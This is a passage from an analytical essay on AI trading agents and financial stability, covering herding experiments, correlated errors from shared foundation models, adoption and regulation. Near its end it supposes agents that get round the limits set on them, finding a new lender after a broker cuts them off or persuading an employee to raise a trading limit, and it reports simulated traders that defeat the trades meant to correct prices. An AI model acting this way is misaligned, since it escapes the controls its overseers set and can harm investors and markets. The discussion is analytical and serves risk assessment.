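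Anand and colleagues also ran the fund game with language models as investors. None of them left when the fund was strong. For a fund in middling condition, economic theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to leave. But some models stayed and others left, because they predicted the others' choices differently despite being identical and having identical instructions. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's condition, their predictions became more alike and they took the same action. Such estimates had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

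In an article about this study, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) calls language models the safer but less predictable choice for financial stability. That is a fair description of the results in the game. However, the models were presumably trained on a lot of economics about exactly this kind of run, and a real panic would resemble the textbook much less than the game did.

Experiments with news are less reassuring. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested three language models from different companies, and all three sold their entire holding after one false headline. The paper then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made similar decisions. Without any false news, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash like that of 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. A g of about 0.47 would produce this increase, if the 9.2 per cent counts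 as the initial shock. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented the extra fall.

The results are compatible because language models seem to disagree when the best choice depends on guessing what others will do, and to agree when a piece of news points clearly one way. Not copying other traders is little protection if everyone is reading the same headline. The size of the simulated crash depends heavily on how much money the agents control compared with everyone else, and nobody has that figure for real markets.

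### Agents that share a design

Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask what happens when many firms build their systems from the same parts.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) divides a trading agent into two layers. The first turns raw market data into a set of features, and the second weighs those features to produce a forecast. Two agents that use the same features may weigh them differently and so produce different forecasts on most days.

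Suppose both agents reduce the market to two scores, one for the recent trend and one for the balance of buy and sell orders. Agent A weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and agent B weights them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Market | Trend score | Order score | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | +1 | −1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Crash | −5 | −4 | −4.8 | −4.2 |

A buys what B sells on the ordinary day, but both sell in the crash. An agent that also measured how cheap the shares had become might have bought, but neither A nor B can represent that. A regulator who compared only their past forecasts would conclude that the market had plenty of variety.

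The model also explains how a quiet market can store up trouble. Leaving out the cost of trading, each agent's position is

position = forecast ÷ (caution × volatility²)

If volatility halves, the agent's target position quadruples. If volatility then doubles to its earlier level, the agent has to sell three-quarters of its holding, at the same time as every other agent that measures volatility the same way. This fits Danielsson and Uthemann's expectation that ordinary days will be calmer and bad days worse. But funds run by people also use rules of this kind, so the effect does not require AI. Qiu and Han present the link between shared features and crashes as a hypothesis that their simulated market is meant to test. The simulation does not establish how similar the features inside real trading systems are.

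Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider agents that all run on one foundation model, meaning a large general model that many companies adapt for their own products. Normally a large number of separate decision-makers makes a system safer, because their errors partly cancel out. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among N agents is

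variance × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / N)

With ρ at 0.2, ten agents have 28 per cent of the variance of one agent, and 1,000 agents have 20.1 per cent. Adding more agents cannot bring it below 20 per cent. Dividing agents into separate groups can stop a fault from spreading between them, but does not help if they all had the fault from the start. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk.

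Nagaraj and Lee's strongest results concern irreversible harm, and they depend heavily on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept the harmful action. That assumption only partly fits trading. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash, but nobody can reverse the bankruptcy of a fund that sold at the bottom. The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that fitting them to real markets is still an open problem.

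The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* reports that two researchers at New York University examined nearly one million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios had become more alike as AI spread, especially at firms that used it more. We would expect this pattern if shared models led to shared trades. But a few technology companies came to dominate share indices in the same years, which would also have made portfolios more similar. Portfolios can also be alike without a common AI model, as those of the hedge funds were in August 2007.

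### How much trading already works this way

Anand and colleagues write that trading based on machine learning makes up 60 to 70 per cent of share trading in the United States and other major markets, citing a 2025 report by other economists. That figure is probably the share for all algorithmic trading, which Frazier estimated at up to 75 per cent in some markets. If both estimates were right for the same market, 80 to 93 per cent of algorithmic trading would use machine learning. That is possible only if machine learning is defined broadly enough to include an execution algorithm that uses a statistical forecast of the day's volume. Even then, learning programs would not necessarily choose the strategy behind most trades.

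Some learning programs are in use. US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and Dou and colleagues report that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. In a 2025 survey by a hedge fund trade association, 58 per cent of managers expected to use more AI in investing, up from 20 per cent two years earlier.

The clearest official assessment is *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter of 1 April 2026 to the chair of the British Parliament's Treasury Committee. Breeden writes that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". She rejects the Treasury Committee's accusation that the Bank of England was waiting to see what happened. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for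 more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank was also working with other countries on simulations of when AI traders would herd, and whether changing the goals firms give them could prevent it.

The letter is eight months old, a long time at the current pace of AI development. It is also about risk to the whole financial system, so AI could be in fairly wide use in research or by small investors without contradicting it. British regulators can supervise technology suppliers directly if the Treasury designates them as critical to the financial system. When Breeden wrote, the Treasury was still gathering evidence and had not designated any. A failure at a widely used AI supplier, which is what worries Nagaraj and Lee most, would therefore have fallen outside that regime.

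Small investors may be getting agents faster than large firms are. According to Wang and Saxena, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. If each held $10,000, which is only a guess, together they would hold $1.5 billion. That is just over a third of the size of the single sale that preceded the flash crash. It is too little to move the whole market for long, but it could easily be enough to disrupt trading in a small company's shares.

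In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents at registered brokers, including whether the agents might herd or make correlated decisions. In experiments, the answers depend on the type of program and what it has read.

Firms' own controls are patchy. Aldridge and Krawciw looked at 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI in regulatory filings, and found that only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. In their poll of finance professionals, 88 per cent had no working system for governing AI agents. The poll was informal, run on LinkedIn, and anyone could choose to answer, so the filings are much better evidence. A manager without a formal AI policy may still have ordinary limits on its orders, which would stop a faulty agent as effectively as any other faulty program.

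### Whether an AI agent is still narrow

A program that learns can still be narrow, and the Q-learning traders are as narrow as AlphaGo. Even the speculators that plan bubbles can plan only within the market. They could not move their money to another country or call the exchange to argue against a trading halt.

They are still a more serious challenge to the generality argument than the programs of 2010. That argument holds that a narrow system cannot plan around the people trying to correct it. The simulated planners did something close to this inside their own domain by exploiting trend followers and overcoming the arbitrageurs whose trades would normally correct the price. If programs like these caused a severe crash in a real market, that would be good evidence that a narrow system can do strategic harm, though not that it can do so outside finance.

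An agent built on a language model can do more than a traditional trading program. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, leave traditional algorithmic trading out of their survey because it follows fixed strategies, whereas an agent can set intermediate goals, use tools and change its approach. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, also says that handing decisions to an agent is not just a more sophisticated form of algorithmic trading. He thinks that agents may come to understand people much better than people understand them. Whether or not he is right about that, a model that can write software, read contracts and compose a persuasive email is still not narrow AI when its owner limits its task to trading shares and perhaps restricts its permissions, because it keeps those other abilities.

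A future crash caused by such agents would therefore not clearly refute the claim that catastrophe requires generality, since defenders of the claim could point out that the systems were general. But that defense would be weak if the agents had not used their generality to cause the crash. In the simulation, the 400 agents deepened the crash by selling when prices fell, as a stop-loss order does.

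To judge a crash involving AI agents, investigators could ask whether a simpler tool would have caused it too. If fixed rules with the same holdings would have produced much the same crash, the agents' wider abilities made no difference, and the case would belong with the crashes of 1987 and 2010. If the agents had found a new lender after their broker cut them off, or persuaded an employee to raise a trading limit, the crash would support the generality argument. The exchange's records of orders and trades would not be enough to distinguish these cases. Investigators would also need to know what each agent had read and what else it had tried to do.
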